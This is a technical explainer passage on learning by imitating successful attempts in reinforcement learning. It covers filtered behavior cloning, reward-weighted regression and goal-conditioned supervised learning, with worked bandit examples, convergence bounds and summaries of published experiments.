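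*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate, while maximum likelihood, the usual objective of supervised learning, maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate. Davis and Recht find that the objective of GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, is close to a third option, the average arcsine of the square root of the success rate. They see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives, since a model that could answer every question correctly would maximize them all.

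### Taking many steps on one batch

Gathering and checking attempts usually takes more resources than training on them, so developers tend to take many training steps on each batch. Only the first is a policy-gradient step, because after it the model is no longer the version that produced the successes.

In the bandit, the two procedures soon give different results. The slope of the success rate is 0.01 at every $q$, so REINFORCE keeps raising $q$ until it always plays the better machine. Imitation on the first batch stops at $q$ = 0.505, where the model matches the recorded proportions, so further training on that batch has no effect.

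Those later steps still serve a purpose. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) show that imitating filtered successes raises a lower bound on the success rate, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short derivation. The success rate of a new policy $\pi$ equals an average over the old policy's attempts, with each success weighted by $p_\pi(\tau)/p_{\pi_0}(\tau)$, the factor by which the new policy makes that attempt more likely. Any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$. Applying this to the weights gives

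$$\rho(\pi) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_0)\,\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\pi(\tau) - \log p_{\pi_0}(\tau) \mid \text{success}\big]\Big).$$

The expectation measures how much better the new policy predicts the old policy's successes than the old policy did. At the start it is zero, and the bound equals the old success rate. The bound rises as imitation improves. For the fully trained bandit policy it is 0.500025, half the true gain.

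This inequality is useful because it doesn't require a perfect fit. If a new policy predicts the old policy's successes better than the old policy does, on average over all the successes the old policy could produce, then its success rate is at least as high. A developer could test the predictions on successes held out from training, though a good score on the training examples alone would be weak evidence.

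Discarding failures also keeps long training on one batch stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training on failures from an old batch can ruin a model. This training pushes down the log-probability of failed attempts, which has no lower bound, so the objective can keep rising without limit. With successes only, the objective has a maximum. However, the model then stays close to the policy that produced the batch, and needs new attempts to get much further.

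### The guarantee, and what can break it

For exact copying, Russo proves that the chance of success cannot fall in any situation, and that in each situation it rises, in relative terms, by at least the action-influence. To see why it cannot fall, suppose the new policy chooses one action and the old policy then takes over. By the identity above, this cannot lower the chance of success. Letting the new policy choose a second action cannot lower it either, so the two-action plan is at least as good as the one-action plan. Repeating the argument with more actions shows that the new policy does at least as well as the old one when it acts throughout. Brun and Sun extend the result to tasks that give rewards along the way, and show what happens over many rounds, which the next section covers.

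If the environment contains no randomness, repeating the actions of a successful attempt always succeeds again. The success-conditioned policy reproduces the mix of successful attempts exactly, so it succeeds every time after one round. Russo notes that text generation is such an environment, because each token simply extends the text. In theory, then, if a fixed rule checks the answers, a language model would need only one round to master every question it has any chance of answering correctly. Real models fall short because they make few attempts per question, copy the successful ones imperfectly, and face new questions later.

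**Luck.** The argument that copying successes produces a perfect policy fails when the environment is random, though the guarantee that it does no harm still holds. A policy can copy the actions in a successful attempt but not the luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which one action succeeds 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The old policy chooses the good action only 1% of the time, so half of its successes come from the good action and half from lucky uses of the bad one. Copying them raises the success rate from about 2% to 50%, whereas always choosing the good action would give 99%. *You Can't Count on Luck* states that, in general, a policy trained this way can reliably reproduce an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to each action.

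**Finite data.** With few successes, chance can move the policy toward the worse action. Suppose we collect 1,000 successes from the two-armed bandit. The better machine supplies 505 of them on average, with a typical random error of about 16. More than a third of the time, the worse machine will supply most of the successes, so the cloned policy will favor it. One such error does little harm because the machines are nearly equal, but the guarantee no longer holds.

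**Imperfect copying.** Russo shows that if a fitted policy's imitation loss is $\Delta$ higher than the exact policy's, their success rates differ by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. Here $M$ is the largest value, over all situations, of how often the exact policy visits a situation divided by how often the old policy's successful attempts visited it. (The proof uses this ratio; the paper's main text prints it upside down.) Without randomness in the environment, $M$ is 1. Even then, the bound is loose for long outputs, because $\Delta$ adds up over the whole attempt. For a 1,000-token answer with an excess loss of 0.001 per token, the bound allows a difference of 71 percentage points.

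The procedure can fail badly in practice, as it did in *Success Can Still Fail* (Ng and Dodgson, 2026). Ng and Dodgson trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to clear unneeded files from a computer. An attempt succeeded if it removed at least 5% of the disposable files, kept the protected ones, and left the system usable. In each round, they started again from the original model and fine-tuned it on successes from up to three recent rounds, plus the same 500 examples each time.

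With the ordinary imitation loss, the models averaged 3.2% success after six rounds, and all three runs ended by round eight because they produced too few successes to continue. Ng and Dodgson also tried the loss proposed in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which gives less weight to low-probability tokens and penalizes drift from the original model. With that loss, the models averaged 61.5% after six rounds and 92.3% after ten.

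The quality of the successes doesn't explain the difference. In a separate test by Ng and Dodgson, models trained with a third loss averaged a 22.2% success rate at round six. New models trained on the same data with the better loss averaged 66.8%.

Russo argues that when success conditioning fails, the failure is visible because the policy barely changes. The file-cleaning models, however, produced enough successes in earlier rounds and then lost the ability. By the lower bound above, if the success rate fell from one round to the next, the new model must have been worse than its predecessor at predicting the predecessor's successes. This can easily happen when each round restarts from the original model and has only a limited sample from which to recover what the previous model had learned.

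### Deciding what counts as success

Many tasks give a score instead of a plain success or failure, so a developer who wants to filter must decide which attempts to keep. Russo describes one way that preserves all the guarantees. Rescale the score to lie between 0 and 1, then flip a biased coin for each attempt, so that an attempt scoring 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7. The chance of "success" then equals the average score. (Weighting each attempt by its score has the same effect without the coin, and leads to the reward-weighted regression of the next section.)

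Developers more often use *return thresholding*, which keeps the attempts whose total reward exceeds some cutoff. Exceeding the cutoff is a *proxy* for what the developer usually wants, a high average total reward. Russo shows that using this proxy can make a round of copying either more effective or harmful.

Russo's example has 100 slot machines, which the old policy plays equally often. One special machine pays about 0.9 nearly every time. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their individual payments tend to be close to 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of one round under different definitions of success. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the same payment distribution shape for all 99 machines, the middle one of those Russo allows.

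| What counts as success | Chance for the special machine | Chance for each other machine | New share of plays on the special machine | New average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (old policy) | – | – | 1% | 0.504 |
| Biased coin | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.24% | 0.501 |

A cutoff of 0.8 more than doubles the gain, because the special machine nearly always passes it and the others usually don't. A cutoff of 0.99 makes the policy worse than before, because the volatile machines pass it about four times as often as the special one, whose payments are good but rarely that high. The guarantee still holds, since the new policy exceeds 0.99 more often, even though it earns less on average.

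Russo separates the two effects in a formula. Let tildes mark quantities that use the proxy. Then, in each situation,

$$\frac{\text{gain from copying proxy successes}}{\text{gain from copying true successes}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \text{correlation}\big(A(s,a), \tilde A(s,a)\big),$$

where each gain is the true advantage of letting the new policy choose one action. The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy distinguishes between actions. The correlation, which Russo calls *alignment*, measures whether it ranks them in the right way. In the simplified example, the alignment is either 1 or −1 because there are only two kinds of machine. The formula gives 2.6 for the cutoff of 0.8 and −0.97 for the cutoff of 0.99. In Russo's full version, the 99 machines differ in volatility, so a high cutoff also favors the most volatile of them, and alignment declines gradually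 before it turns negative.

The best cutoff therefore depends on why scores vary. Omori and colleagues tested a filter that kept the top 10% of attempts on simulated walking and running tasks, where chance plays little part. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, filtering raised the average score from 53.9 to 60.8 when the recordings came from a single, partly trained policy, and from 14.6 to 69.4 when they mixed attempts from many stages of training. This fits Russo's account, since a high score in the mixed recordings was good evidence of better actions.

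A stricter filter also leaves less data to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that in some long tasks, a filter strict enough to yield the best policy would discard almost all of the data.

When chance plays a large part, the score of a single attempt is a poor guide to the quality of its actions. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba therefore group attempts so that an attempt's group does not depend on its luck. They then label each attempt with its group's average return and train a policy to act as attempts with a high average did. They compared this with conditioning on each attempt's own return in three games of chance, scaled so that the best possible average was 1. The scores rose from −0.02 to 1.0 in a gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a randomized opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The method is more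 complex than filtered cloning because it also has to learn a model of the environment's randomness and estimate average returns.

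## Reward-weighted regression: what many rounds converge to

Reward-weighted regression keeps every attempt and weights each recorded action in proportion to the reward that followed it. An action followed by a reward of 0.7 gets seven times the weight of one followed by 0.1. If every reward is 1 or 0, failures get no weight, and the method is the same as filtered behavior cloning.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that an exact fit to the weighted data multiplies each action's probability by the ratio

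$$\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)},$$

where $Q_k$ and $V_k$ are the values under the policy of round $k$. Success conditioning uses the same ratio, with the chance of success in place of expected reward. Anything we can prove about repeating one method therefore holds for the other.

### From a payoff rule to robot arms

The method grew out of the "relative payoff procedure", which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1989. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) showed that under certain conditions this procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even when it changes the policy's parameters by large amounts. A policy gradient lacks this guarantee because it gives the right direction only for small steps.

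Their proof uses *expectation-maximization*, a statistical method for fitting a model when some data are missing. Here the missing data are the actions that a successful policy would take. The method estimates them by weighting the current policy's attempts by reward, fits a new policy to the weighted attempts, and repeats. Each fit raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward, so the expected reward cannot fall. This bound is a slightly tighter form of the one in the section on filtered cloning.

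Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, describe the same process as alternating between finding better data and imitating it. They add that repeated supervised learning may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

The name comes from *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007). Peters and Schaal wanted a robot arm to move its hand along a set path with as little unnecessary effort as possible, without a model of the arm's physics. Two simulated arms first made random movements to collect data. Each arm then practiced with its current policy, plus random noise in the motor commands, and refitted the policy to the reward-weighted results. After about two hours of practice, the three-joint arm used almost the same commands as the mathematically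 optimal controller. The seven-joint arm practiced for about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, though its commands were further from optimal.

Peters and Schaal scored each command separately, so controlling their arms never required sacrificing immediate reward to benefit a later move. Other researchers soon extended the method to whole sequences of actions, and in 2019 Peng and colleagues adapted it to deep neural networks.

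### How small preferences compound

Brun and Sun write out the result of $k$ exact rounds:

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\; \frac{Q_0(s,a)\, Q_1(s,a) \cdots Q_{k-1}(s,a)}{V_0(s)\, V_1(s) \cdots V_{k-1}(s)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action in a situation and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's share therefore depends on its starting probability and the product of its Q-values over all the rounds.

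In the two-armed bandit from the previous section, the machines pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and one round closed only 1% of the gap to the best policy. The Q-values never change because nothing follows the choice of machine. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the better machine by the same factor, 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the odds grow exponentially.

| Rounds | Odds of the better machine | Share of plays | Success rate | Gap closed |
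|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 to 1 | 50.5% | 0.50005 | 1% |
| 35 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.5017 | 34% |
| 100 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.5038 | 76% |
| 230 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 0.5049 | 98% |

If the machines paid out with probabilities 0.005 and 0.015 instead, the odds would triple each round and pass 99 to 1 in round five. Adding 0.49 to every reward would turn this problem into the slow one in the table. The method needs nonnegative rewards, so adding a constant is sometimes necessary. Štrupl and colleagues note that such shifts preserve the best policy but can slow convergence.

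Other ways of making rewards positive can change which policy is best. Peters and Schaal transformed rewards nonlinearly, assuming this would preserve the best policy. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample. One action always pays 1. The other is a gamble that pays 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, so it averages 2/3. If we replace each reward $r$ with $3^r$, the sure payment becomes 3 and the gamble averages 11/3. Starting from even odds, one round of training on the transformed rewards raises the probability of choosing the gamble only to 55%. But this small error compounds over rounds, just as a small real advantage would, and after 23 rounds the probability is 99% and the average payment has fallen from 0.83 to 0.67.

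In tasks with several steps, the Q-values change as the later moves improve. The newcomers' bus has a Q-value of 0.6 in every round. Their train starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.8 once everyone at the junction boards the express. After $k$ rounds, the odds of the train against the bus are therefore

$$\frac{0.2}{0.6} \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The first round cuts the train's odds to a third, and each later round raises them by a third. The train becomes more likely than the bus in round five, and its odds pass 99 to 1 in round 21. By then, 79.8% of journeys arrive on time, close to the 80% maximum without cycling.

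### Where the loop ends

For years it was unclear whether the loop always ends at the best policy. Expectation-maximization generally guarantees only that the process approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, and better policies may exist elsewhere. Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression reaches the best expected reward if all rewards are positive, the starting policy gives every action some probability, and each round is exact. Their proof covers continuous actions, such as motor commands, but not neural networks that only approximate the policy. They also ran the exact update in a small simulated maze from 100 random starting policies, and average performance rose smoothly to the optimum.

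Russo nevertheless listed the convergence of repeated success conditioning as an open question in 2026. Brun and Sun answered it that October, and noted that Štrupl and colleagues had already proved a similar result under the name reward-weighted regression. Brun and Sun proved that the expected reward converges to the best that any policy can achieve using only actions in the starting policy's support, even if some rewards are zero and the starting policy never takes some actions.

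The proof has three steps:

1. The expected reward from each situation never falls from one round to the next, and it cannot exceed the best possible. All the Q-values and values therefore settle toward limits.
2. Suppose that in some situation, the best supported action's Q-value settled 10% above the policy's average. Every later round would then multiply that action's probability by about 1.1, until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. So in the limit, the policy does as well in every situation as its best supported action would.
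3. This condition is known as the *Bellman optimality equation*. In the problems Brun and Sun consider, only the values of an optimal policy satisfy it.

Step 2 fails for an action with a starting probability of zero, such as cycling in the commute. Repetition therefore removes the later-moves limit but not the missing-actions limit. (These results also assume a single goal; the next section covers policies that serve several.)

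The exact loop never drops an action that could still be useful. An action loses all its probability only if its Q-value is zero, which means the policy never earns any reward after taking it.

In a one-step problem, equally good actions keep their starting proportions, as the section on small games explained. The loop therefore ends at the optimal policy closest to the starting policy, measured by the KL divergence from the new policy to the old.

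Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning has the same tendency in large models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning left the models' performance on unrelated tasks almost unchanged, while supervised training on outside answers reduced it considerably. To find the cause, they compared algorithms that differed in whether they learned from failures and whether they used the model's own fresh attempts or fixed data. The use of fresh attempts explained the difference. A version that gave successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, which the previous section showed amounts to imitating fresh successes, also stayed close to the original model.

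### How many rounds it takes

For one-step problems, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best supported reward grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If $D$ is the starting probability of the best action and $E$ is its reward divided by the second-best reward, then it is enough to run

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\log E}\, \log\!\left(\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

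rounds. For the bandit, closing 99% of the gap means $\varepsilon = 0.00005$, and the formula gives about 495 rounds. The $k$-round formula shows that 265 are enough, so the bound is within a factor of two.

When the two best actions are almost equal, $\log E$ is close to zero and this bound becomes very large. Brun and Sun therefore prove a second bound, $\log(1/D)/\varepsilon$, which does not depend on the difference between the two actions.

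For longer tasks they assume *discounting*, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The number of rounds needed is then at most of order $1/\varepsilon^p$, where the exponent $p$ depends on the task and can be very large. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best possible value is 1, and every situation offers an action worth at least 0.5 under the starting policy. The simplest version of their bound then has an exponent of about 98. Choosing its free parameter well lowers this to about 66, but the bound still requires more than $10^{19}$ rounds to guarantee a result within 0.5 of the best.

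This bound is of almost no use to a developer deciding how long to train. Brun and Sun describe it as a worst case and expect that typical problems may converge faster. Štrupl and colleagues show that with finitely many situations and actions, the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round on average, but they do not show how soon this begins.

The early phase can be long because an action becomes less likely while the later moves are still poor. In the commute, the newcomers' bad choices at the junction cut the train's odds by only a factor of three, because a single round corrected those choices. If the correction had taken ten rounds, with the train's Q-value at 0.2 throughout, the odds would have fallen to about 1 in 59,000. Growing by a third per round, they would have taken another 39 rounds to recover.

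Brun and Sun's proof allows for this kind of delay. It compares the loop with *value iteration*, a dynamic-programming method that accounts for one more future step on each pass. The loop may need many rounds to match one pass, and the proof uses a longer block of rounds for each successive pass, which is why the exponent can become so large. Value iteration needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ passes, but it requires known or estimated Q-values.

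### Actions that a finite sample loses

The theorems assume that each round uses exact probabilities. A real loop draws a limited number of attempts, and if it exactly copies the action frequencies among the successful ones, it never again takes an action missing from one round's successes. In the delayed version of the commute, a batch of 10,000 journeys at the train's low point would probably include none by train. The loop would then never return to the train, even though the train had become the better choice. Poor later moves can thus eliminate an action that the starting policy took half the time.

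*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that retraining a simple text model on samples of its own output follows the *Wright–Fisher process*, a standard model of how gene variants spread or disappear by chance in a finite population. A rare form keeps the same frequency on average, but once a sample omits it, it cannot return. Selecting for success acts like natural selection, because better actions appear more often in the next round's training data.

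A standard formula from population genetics gives the chance that the worse machine eventually takes over completely. In the bandit, where the better machine has an advantage of 2% per round, that chance is about 12% with 100 successes per round and about two in a billion with 1,000. A single round of 1,000 successes favored the worse machine more than a third of the time, but over many rounds these errors nearly always cancel out.

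They do not cancel out for an initially rare action. Suppose an action starts with a probability of one in a million and succeeds 20% of the time, while every other action succeeds 10% of the time. Its odds double each round, and since $2^{20}$ is about a million, it reaches even odds after 20 rounds in theory.

Now suppose each round consists of 10,000 attempts. The first round has about a 1% chance of including the action and a 0.2% chance of including a success with it. If one such success occurs, it is one of about 1,000 successes, so the action's probability jumps from one in a million to one in a thousand. Later rounds still have about a one-in-five chance of losing the action again, so it takes over in only about one in 600 runs. Running more rounds does not help, because almost every run has lost the action after the first round. A larger first round would help, but it would take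 about five million attempts to produce one success with the action on average.

Exact theory therefore greatly understates how hard it is to learn rare actions. In the formula for one-step problems, the starting probability appears only inside a logarithm, so making the action a thousand times rarer adds just ten rounds. But with a fixed number of attempts, the same change makes the action about a thousand times less likely to be found.

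**Exploration.** Russo suggests adding exploration when collecting data, so that the attempts include actions the current policy would rarely or never take. Suppose the example has 100 possible actions, and the policy picks one at random in a tenth of its attempts. Each action then gets about ten random tries per round, and the chance that the good action succeeds at least once in the first round rises from 0.2% to about 86%. This works even for an action with a starting probability of zero.

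However, random attempts with worse actions also succeed sometimes, and the loop imitates those successes too. If exploration never stops, the policy settles at choosing the best action about 89% of the time. A developer can avoid this by reducing exploration once the best action is common, but reducing it too early brings back the original problem. Peters and Schaal's robots adjusted their exploration automatically, because each fit re-estimated the amount of noise from the reward-weighted attempts.

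**Generalization.** A neural network rarely gives an action zero probability just because the action was missing from its training data. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compared networks trained over several generations with the Wright–Fisher process. The networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and they lost variety more slowly than the process predicts. They also preserved faulty variants.

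Such smoothing gives the rare action a new chance in each round, but it does not help much on its own. If the network kept the action's probability at one in a million, the chance of at least one success would rise from 0.2% in the first round to only about 4% over 20 rounds.

Generalization helps more when good actions resemble each other. Suppose an action is a number, such as the force of a push, and the starting policy draws it from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is highest at 5 and falls off gradually on both sides, in proportion to $e^{-(a-5)^2/50}$. In a first round of 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one push exceeds 5 is about 0.03%. But stronger pushes in that range receive higher rewards, so the fitted curve shifts upward, and the next round samples around the new center. With exact fits, the mean is 4 after 100 rounds, and about 13 in every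 1,000 pushes exceed 5.

A loop that treated each force as a separate action would stay within the range of its first sample. The bell curve gets past that range because it gives nearby forces similar probabilities and because, in this example, rewards rise steadily toward the best force. If the best action were nothing like the moderately successful ones, shifting the curve would not lead to it. Researchers disagree about how far language models can extend their abilities this way, as a later section explains.

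## Goal-conditioned supervised learning: relabeling failures as successes

Filtered cloning and reward-weighted regression learn only from attempts that earned some reward, so they have little training data when success is rare. *Hindsight relabeling* lets a policy learn from the failures too. Someone who boards the wrong train to work and ends up in a village has still shown how to get to the village. If a policy takes a goal $g$ as an extra input, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, any attempt can serve as a successful example for the goal it reached.

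Leslie Kaelbling proposed relabeling in 1993 to help estimate Q-values. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues dropped the Q-values and imitated the relabeled attempts. They call their loop *goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL).

### How the loop works

Each round of GCSL has four steps:

1. **Command.** Draw a goal at random and let the current policy try to reach it for $T$ steps.
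2. **Record.** Store the situations and actions of the attempt.
3. **Relabel.** For every pair of moments in the attempt, note that the action at the earlier moment was a way to reach the later situation. An attempt of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples.
4. **Clone.** Train the policy to predict the action from the situation and the relabeled goal, using all attempts so far.

GCSL needs no reward, filter or human demonstrations. The commanded goal influences what the policy does during an attempt, but the training step doesn't use it, so a policy that heads for the office and misses gets no signal that it missed.

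GCSL trains a policy to be at the goal when the attempt ends, however long the route, so the policy could in principle learn detours. But Ghosh and colleagues found that their trained policies took fairly direct paths.

### The guarantee

Ghosh and colleagues prove that GCSL maximizes a lower bound on the quantity a user cares about:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C.$$

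- $J(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ ends at the commanded goal, averaged over goals.
- $J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)$ is the imitation objective. For each attempt by the old policy, add up the log-probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the recorded actions when its command is the goal the attempt actually reached. Then average over attempts.
- $T$ is the number of steps in an attempt.
- $\alpha$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the old policy. It is the largest *total variation distance* between them in any situation, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of actions.
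- $C$ is a number that does not depend on $\pi$.

The proof first estimates the new policy's success from the old policy's attempts. A standard trust-region result bounds the error of this estimate, which gives the $\alpha^2$ term. Only attempts that reached their commanded goal count in the estimate, and each contributes the log-probability of its actions. The last step adds the log-probabilities for the relabeled failures. These are never positive, so adding them cannot raise the total, and it remains a lower bound.

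With 50-step attempts, as in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, the penalty is $9{,}800\,\alpha^2$. Keeping it below 0.1 requires an $\alpha$ of at most about 0.003, so training could not shift any action's probability by more than 0.3 percentage points in any situation. The penalty reaches 1, the highest value $J$ can take, at an $\alpha$ of about 0.01, and useful training changes a policy far more than that.

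The inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, used in the section on filtered cloning, gives a bound of the same form without the penalty. The relabeled failures are a more serious source of slack, because each lowers the bound without providing any information about success at the commanded goals. Ghosh and colleagues show that this slack disappears if the policy never misses, or if its misses and hits consist of the same trajectories. A policy that is still learning will rarely meet either condition.

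They prove a more useful result for environments without randomness, where every attempt is a perfect demonstration for the goal it reached. If the old policy gives every action some probability, the policy that maximizes $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ is therefore optimal. A policy within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of it everywhere loses less than $\varepsilon T$ in success rate. A single dataset is enough if it covers everything, so the theorem does not involve a loop.

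### Five simulated tasks

Ghosh and colleagues compared GCSL with two reinforcement-learning methods: TD3-HER, which learns Q-values from relabeled attempts, and PPO, a policy-gradient method that cannot use relabeling. They measured the distance from the goal at the last step, over five runs per task.

| Task | GCSL compared with the other two methods |
|---|---|
| Moving through four connected rooms | About as good as the better one, or better |
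| Pushing a block with a robot arm | Better by a large margin |
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | Better by a small margin |
| Opening a cabinet door to a set angle | Slightly worse than PPO |
| Turning a valve with a nine-jointed claw | Better by a large margin |

GCSL was also less sensitive than TD3-HER to network size and training frequency. With 200 expert demonstrations of block pushing, GCSL learned faster than it did from scratch, while TD3-HER hardly improved on a policy cloned from the demonstrations.

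To test whether the loop mattered, the researchers collected all the data with random actions and kept the rest of the method the same. GCSL then learned much more slowly. These tasks involve little randomness, so the theory suggests that a large enough random dataset would have sufficed. The loop therefore probably helped by providing data from situations that random actions seldom produce. For example, an arm that moves at random rarely pushes a block across a table, but a policy that can already push it a short way gets the block to new positions and can learn from there.

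In this respect GCSL loosens the missing-actions limit, but only for outcomes that its own attempts happen to reach. Ghosh and colleagues name exploration as its main weakness. After 10,000 random steps, their system always took the action to which its network assigned the highest probability.

### Commanding a score instead of a place

A goal can also be a score. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to follow commands such as "obtain this much reward in this many steps". The name refers to a reversal of roles. A Q-value takes an action as input and predicts the reward, while their network takes a desired reward as input and predicts the action. (The Decision Transformer does the same with a larger network, and the next section covers versions of it that retrain on their own attempts.)

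The training loop starts from random attempts and labels each one with the reward it earned and the time it took. To steer the policy toward high scores, the system stores only the best attempts so far and sets the target return for each new attempt between the average of the best few and one standard deviation above it. The targets are therefore slightly higher than the returns the policy usually achieves, and any attempt that reaches its target becomes training data.

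Srivastava and colleagues ran upside-down reinforcement learning 20 times on each of four tasks. It beat both comparison methods on a game of dodging fireballs. On a swimming task, it beat two of the three comparison methods and matched the third. It solved Lunar Lander but did worse than the best comparison method, and it was much slower to balance a double pendulum. When they withheld all reward until the end of each attempt, the comparison methods became unstable, slowed down or failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance.

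They also checked whether the trained policy followed its commands or tried to maximize its return every time. On Lunar Lander, the correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98, although most of the later training data had returns near the maximum. Some other trained policies did not produce very low returns on request.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that in a random environment, a relabeled attempt shows only one way a command *can* succeed, which may not be the best. Two later analyses show how serious this problem can be.

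### Averaging over goals

Eysenbach and colleagues show that a round of relabeling and cloning amounts to two operations. The data come from attempts at many goals, and relabeling discards the information about which goal the policy was pursuing. So the round begins by averaging the policies for all goals:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g \mid s)\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g),$$

where $p(g \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ on which the policy was pursuing $g$. It then conditions this average on reaching each goal:

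$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) = \bar\pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\bar Q(s,a,g)}{\bar V(s,g)}.$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the chance of reaching $g$ after action $a$ if the averaged policy chooses the later actions, and $\bar V$ is the average of $\bar Q$ over actions. This second operation is success conditioning, and it never makes the averaged policy worse. But the averaged policy can be much worse at reaching $g$ than the policy that was given $g$ as its goal, and the improvement may not make up the difference.

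*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a very simple example with two levers and two lights. Each lever turns on its own light 60% of the time and the other light 40% of the time. The user asks for each light equally often. The best policy always pulls the lever that matches the request and succeeds 60% of the time.

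Suppose GCSL starts from this best policy. Averaged over requests, the policy pulls each lever half the time. Of the attempts that turned on the left light, 60% used the left lever and 40% used the right one. The cloned policy copies those proportions, so its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Its success rate stays at 52% in further rounds, and more data would not raise it.

In another one-step example, Eysenbach and colleagues find that one round of training lowers the reward by about 13%. They assume a perfect fit to unlimited data, so a larger network would not remove the problem.

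### How this fits with a lower bound

The lever example is consistent with the guarantee by Ghosh and colleagues. With a single step, $T(T-1)$ is zero, so their penalty is zero and only the slack from relabeling remains.

The best policy never pulls the right lever when the request is for the left light. But in 40% of the relabeled examples, the "wrong" lever turned on a light by luck. The best policy gives those actions a probability of zero, so its imitation objective is minus infinity, while the 52% policy gives them a probability of 0.4 and has an objective of −0.67. The round has therefore raised $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ as far as possible while lowering the success rate.

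Without the penalty, the constant is 0.6, so the bound for the new policy is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. The true success rate of 0.52 satisfies this, as any success rate would. A lower bound is useful only if it stays close to the quantity it bounds or at least rises and falls with it, and this one does neither.

### Getting worse every round

In the lever example, the damage happens in the first round, but Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that in some tasks every round lowers the chance of reaching at least one goal. One of their examples has three actions and three goals, though two of each are enough to show why this happens.

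Suppose a red button produces outcome A 70% of the time and outcome B 30% of the time. A green button produces B 40% of the time and otherwise nothing useful. The user asks for A and B equally often, so the best policy is to press red when asked for A and green when asked for B. In the table, the policy starts by pressing the buttons at random. The table also includes a corrected method, which the next subsection explains.

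| Rounds | GCSL: share of green when asked for B | GCSL: success at B | Corrected: share of green | Corrected: success at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35.0% | 50% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% | 64% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% | 70% | 37.0% |
| 4 | 14% | 31.4% | 76% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 9% | 30.9% | 81% | 38.1% |

The first round helps with both goals. It teaches the policy to press red whenever the user asks for A, which doubles the success rate for A from 35% to 70%. But those presses also produce B 30% of the time, and relabeling turns each of these accidents into a demonstration of how to get B. From the second round on, these accidental demonstrations outnumber the ones that come from deliberately pressing green. The policy gradually stops pressing green, and its success rate for B falls toward 30%, below the random policy's 35%.

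By the same arithmetic, if the user requests a goal on a fraction $w$ of attempts, and no other goal calls for its best action, that action survives repeated rounds only if it is more than $1/w$ times as good as the alternative. Green would have to be more than twice as good as red, but it is only a third better. For a goal that makes up a tenth of requests, the best action would have to be more than ten times as good. Keeping all earlier attempts, as GCSL does, slows the best action's decline but does not stop it.

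Always taking the most probable action, as Ghosh and colleagues did, offers some protection. With the levers, a cloned policy that gives the correct one a 60% probability would then pull it every time. This fails when requests are unbalanced. If only a third of the requests are for B, 60% of the B outcomes come from pressing red, even with a perfect starting policy. The most probable action for B is then the wrong one.

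### One goal, and a correction for several

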